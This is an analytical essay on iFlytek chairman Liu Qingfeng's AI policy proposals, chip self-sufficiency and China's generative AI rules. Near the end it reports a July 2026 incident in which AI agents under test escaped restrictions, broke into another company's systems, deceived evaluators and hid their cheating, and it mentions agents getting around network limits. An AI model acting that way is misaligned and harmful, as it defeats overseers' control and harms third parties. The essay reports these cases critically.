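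Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how likely a laboratory was to lose its foreign supply. The risk was clear for iFlytek, which the United States had placed on the Entity List twice. 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) reports that iFlytek trained and ran its September 2026 model entirely on Chinese computing power. No American licence decision could have stopped that work. Other Chinese laboratories had more choice. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the model that made it famous, and it did far more than iFlytek to narrow the gap with American developers. On that evidence, Liu's two aims did conflict, and the companies that put speed first caught up faster but remained exposed to further export controls.

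In March 2025, a year after the call for a national AI plan (CGTN, 2024), Liu asked the state to pay more of the cost. According to Ma (2025), in *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour*, he wanted special funds for companies that develop Chinese AI chips and companies that train large models on them. He also wanted state-owned enterprises to give priority to buying models developed on these chips. He said the software for Chinese chips was still weak, with gaps in open-source training frameworks and development platforms.

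There is a good case for the first request, because a company that adapts a training method to Chinese chips makes them more useful to everyone but cannot charge its competitors for the benefit. The request about purchasing is harder to defend. Liu said at the time that every publicly downloadable large model except Spark had been trained on Nvidia's chips. If he was right, a preference for models trained on Chinese chips would have favoured only his own company's model among those available for download.

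Later that year an official open challenge, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, invited teams to develop a Chinese chip for training large models. By 2027 the chip should work with more than 90 per cent of large models and reach at least 90 per cent of the speed of advanced foreign chips in half-precision arithmetic, which uses a shortened number format common in AI training. The challenge also requires greater memory bandwidth and capacity, since limits on these had held iFlytek back on long texts.

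## What Liu said about risk and regulation

The effect on jobs was the only social risk mentioned in press accounts of Liu's March 2023 programme. According to 中国电子报's summary, the sixth measure was based on a forecast that general cognitive AI would greatly widen the range of occupations that machines could assist or replace. Liu wanted researchers to work out which occupations would disappear or change. He then wanted the state to revise its rules on moving staff out of redundant posts and finding them new ones.

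Chinese officials had used the terms 分流 (diverting staff) and 再就业 (re-employment) in the late 1990s, when state-owned enterprises laid off tens of millions of workers. The measure therefore treated AI as a new cause of a familiar problem. It relied on other jobs being available, and the accounts contain no mention of income support for people who could not find one.

Neither the Chinese summary nor the South China Morning Post's mentions harmful content, privacy or loss of control (an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it). The closest thing to a privacy safeguard is the condition in ChinaTalk's version that data sharing be lawful. Liu's separate proposal on clinic software was about using AI to catch doctors' mistakes, and the accounts do not discuss mistakes the software might make.

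Other business leaders did raise privacy that week. On the same newspaper page, Lei Jun of Xiaomi warned that electric cars collect their owners' routes and biometric details, and asked for data-security standards covering a car's whole life.

### Other voices at the 2023 session

The South China Morning Post's report on Liu also mentions an official named Wang, who seems much more cautious. According to the report, Wang raised ethical concerns and said China must "wait and see" about catching up with ChatGPT, because such models often give unpredictable or inaccurate answers.

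This was Wang Zhigang, the minister of science and technology, but the newspaper's original report of his remarks, *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023), differs. On 5 March Wang said that ChatGPT's real-time results were "very difficult to achieve" and that China would have to wait and see whether it could match OpenAI. He spoke about ethics separately, and the newspaper itself added the comment on unpredictable answers as background. Wang was less confident than Liu about catching up, but he did not ask anyone to slow down.

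China Daily's bilingual news page quotes Wang as saying that China must consider how to regulate the ethics of science and technology, to gain the benefits and avoid the harm. Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023) reports that his ministry told reporters on 24 February that rules for AI were coming. Anyone proposing a national AI programme at the March session could have known this.

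Nine members of the CPPCC came closer than Liu to asking for regulation. Zheng (2023) reports in *Reform Education to Foster Responsible Use of ChatGPT* that they jointly called on the state to support Chinese systems like ChatGPT for use in education, and to set standards for them. One of the nine, Gao Xinbo, president of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said ChatGPT had been trained mainly on English and on too little Chinese. The group wanted rules to keep domestic systems in line with China's values and the needs of schools. Liu also wanted large models in schools, but the accounts of his programme mention no such condition.

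### From the April draft to the July rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a month after Liu's proposal, and took comments until 10 May. According to the official text of the final rules, the Interim Measures, a CAC meeting approved them on 23 May. Six other bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, also agreed to them, and all seven issued them on 13 July.

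The July text was much milder than the draft. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), written for the law firm Han Kun, compares the two versions, as does *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023). An earlier Han Kun commentary (2023) quotes the draft's scope, and PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers the change in penalties.

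| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products to serve the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve them |
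| Users' identity | Providers must verify it | No such requirement |
| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | All providers, before launch | Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties in the rules themselves | Include fines and termination of service | Warnings, public criticism and orders to correct, then suspension |

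The Interim Measures cover anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. This includes companies that supply a model through a programming interface for others to build on. A university that trains a model, or a company that uses one for its own paperwork, is not covered unless it offers the service to the public in China. iFlytek could therefore develop Spark without following the Interim Measures, but had to comply once it opened the model to the public.

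Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, pornographic or false and harmful. Providers must also try to prevent discrimination, and the July text added age, occupation, health and other grounds to those listed in the draft. They must label generated images and video, protect what users type, and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service, a duty that matters for Liu's company, which sells study tablets.

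Under article 9, a service's provider has the legal responsibilities of an online content producer. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, explain that this was new in Chinese regulation. Earlier law generally held a technical service liable for content only if it knew, or should have known, that the content broke the law. If a chatbot slanders someone, its provider is now in much the same position as a website that wrote the slander itself. A provider that finds unlawful output must also stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

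Some Chinese commentators thought that treating a company as both the author of the content and the operator of the service put too heavy a burden on it. Zou and Zhang disagree, because a company's training choices directly affect what its model writes. Their argument is good for ordinary questions but weaker when a user works hard to extract a forbidden answer. They concede that the rules put far more responsibility on providers than on users.

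For training, companies must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must give data labelers clear instructions, train them, and check samples of their work. These labeling requirements seem to cover the people who write and rank answers for supervised training and RLHF.

Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. It is unclear exactly which services meet that description, but a chatbot open to millions of people is an obvious candidate. The filing describes the type of service, where the provider will use it, the type of algorithm and the provider's own assessment of the algorithm. The provider must report any changes within ten days.

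The Interim Measures are less lenient than their softer penalties suggest. They first refer offences to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which have their own fines. The milder warnings and orders apply where those laws have no penalty, and serious cases can still lead to prosecution.

Liu's programme and the Interim Measures hardly overlap on risk. The Measures do not mention job losses, the one social risk he had raised, and neither text addresses loss of control. They overlap more on industry. Articles 5 and 6 of the Measures encourage joint work between companies and research institutes, domestic chips, shared computing power and public platforms for training data, all of which Liu had requested. However, Duan and colleagues link these articles to American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which worried the whole industry.

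### iFlytek's filing and Liu's own view

Liu does not appear to have said publicly whether he approved of the Interim Measures. He launched Spark four days before the comment period on the draft closed. The final rules took effect on 15 August, the day he presented Spark 2.0. TechNode's *iFlytek unveils updated LLM SparkDesk V2.0 and new product iFlyCode 1.0* (2023) reports that he demonstrated the model's ability to write code and to work with more than text.

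On 31 August iFlytek announced that it was in the first group of companies to complete their filing (Ma, 2023, *iFlytek files in accordance with AI measures*). It opened Spark to the public on 5 September, after the authorities had approved the service (Ma, 2023, *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public*). Liu promised that day to build "a personal AI assistant for every person" (Qian, 2023, *China’s IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*). If he ever gave investors an opinion of the rules, he most likely did so at iFlytek's results briefings in April and August.

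iFlytek's filing doesn't show that Liu approved of the rules, because any company that wanted to serve the public would have filed whatever its chairman thought of them. Jia and Wang point out that the July text no longer explicitly required companies to file before serving the public. But iFlytek waited for official approval before it opened Spark, so in practice the filing worked much like a licence.

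iFlytek's interests do not settle the question either. Checking output and training data costs money, but the system also hindered foreign competitors. Article 20 allows the CAC to have other bodies block foreign services that break the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the licences China required. The store cited an earlier regulation on synthetic media. Chinese developers with approved models stood to gain from that kind of enforcement.

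### Law and ethics in the 2024 plan

In March 2024, a year after the seven measures, Liu explicitly included law in his proposal for a national development plan for general AI. The plan would build on the broader AI plan of 2017 and fix its weaknesses. China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) lists legal frameworks and ethical considerations among the plan's subjects, after computing power, data, evaluation standards, research and talent.

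China Trade News gives a fuller version of the proposals, with five main measures. Liu wanted five years of special state funding for research on general-purpose models, and government bonds to pay for local computing centres. He also wanted a domestic software industry built around Chinese models, and a national data platform that leading companies and state laboratories could use first and cheaply. The fourth measure was about evaluating models, and the fifth was about basic research. After these five, in a closing list that also covers education, Liu called on the state to speed up legislation on general AI and fund research on its ethics. The article does not report what he wanted the law to permit or forbid.

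Zou and Zhang note that the State Council had already put a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan in June 2023, so Liu was supporting something that officials had said they intended to do.

Parts of Liu's five measures concern safety. Under basic research, he included trustworthy methods of training and running models, and how large models acquire new abilities. He also wanted China to use only independent and controllable models in sensitive and strategic fields. This repeats his argument for a domestic technical base, but on security grounds.

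Liu proposed that national bodies and leading companies publish trusted standards and test models regularly, to help industries choose between models and to stop developers from gaming the rankings. These tests were not meant to assess safety, and a model could score well on them and still be dangerous. Liu had good reason to complain about unreliable tests, although iFlytek published some loosely described comparisons of its own.

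### Jobs ahead of loss of control

In an interview with 每日经济新闻 on 22 October 2026, Liu said that AI had no real self-awareness and that present facts did not support fears of a "total loss of control". He argued that systems that seem to rewrite their own code are following human instructions in a restricted environment, and that people set the limits of what they can do. He would not rule out self-awareness or loss of control in future.

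He took misuse more seriously. He said a very strong model with no limits on its use could help people hack computer systems or steal a bank's secrets, so governance had to keep pace. He did not propose a specific rule for this in the interview.

Liu's main concern was still jobs, but on a far larger scale than in 2023. He estimated that within five years, or ten at most, 10 to 20 per cent of people might be enough to produce everything society now needs. He gave no calculation for this guess. He called a social safety net his "No. 1 suggestion" at that year's NPC session, although 郑 and 杨's interview from the session covers only retraining and help for one-person businesses.

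Liu also asked whether the working week could fall from five days to three, and the working day from eight hours to four. That would be a 12-hour week, 30 per cent of the 40-hour one. Even if everyone worked only those hours, they would supply more labour than his forecast requires. This may be why he suggested paying people for activities that are not currently jobs, such as exercising every day or singing well.

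Official policy was moving in a similar direction, though much more modestly. On 23 October, the day after the interview, the State Council's General Office issued an opinion on employment and AI, calling for care over the scope, intensity and pace of AI's use in labour-intensive industries.

The best reply to Liu's ranking is an incident from July 2026. According to CCTV's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise escaped their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. They also deceived the evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, and no human had told them to do any of this. A United Nations scientific panel on AI examined the case in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, on the risk of losing human control.

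This undercuts Liu's argument in two ways. He relied on the restricted environment, which failed in July, and he treated self-awareness as the warning sign, though an agent can escape control without it. Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University of China, told CCTV that such a system intends no harm while it looks for a way to solve its problem. He sees the real risk as the system choosing unacceptable means.

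Three weeks before Liu's interview, Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its newest models after an agent got around network restrictions.

Liu can fairly answer that he meant total loss of control, whereas the July agents escaped one test, and people found out and responded. Some experts also share his doubts. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), an article on the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. But 钟 also finds that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

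Liu's forecast makes his ranking of the risks harder to defend. If AI can do most of the world's productive work within ten years, it will be far more capable than today's systems and will run factories, offices and public services. A failure of control would then do much more damage, so the weakness of present systems offers little reassurance. Governments also do not have to choose between these risks. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that the roboticist Chen Xiaoping listed public safety disasters and threats to people's livelihoods side by side as prominent risks.

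### Human review and who would enforce it

Eleven days after the interview, Liu proposed safeguards in an article for People's Daily. He wrote that companies should specify which data an AI system may use, which operations need confirmation and which judgements a professional must review. They should also make it possible to trace what happened when something goes wrong. His example was iFlytek's medical assistant, which leaves the final judgement to the doctor. He also wrote that AI marking in schools depends on accurate explanations, suitable content and protection of pupils' information.

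These are sensible controls for software that acts for its users, and they cover privacy and harmful content, which the accounts of his 2023 programme left out. But they work only if the software cannot get around them, and the July agents got around theirs. The article presents the safeguards as matters of product design and working procedure and does not propose a regulator to check them.

Liu asked for outside checks in one field, health care. 郑 and 杨 report that in March 2026 he proposed that the state set entry standards for AI family doctors and health assistants, with requirements for accuracy and data security. The authorities would keep monitoring the products in use, and rules would define who is responsible for what. This is the most detailed regulation he is known to have proposed. It would protect patients and also suit iFlytek, whose medical assistant was already widely used.
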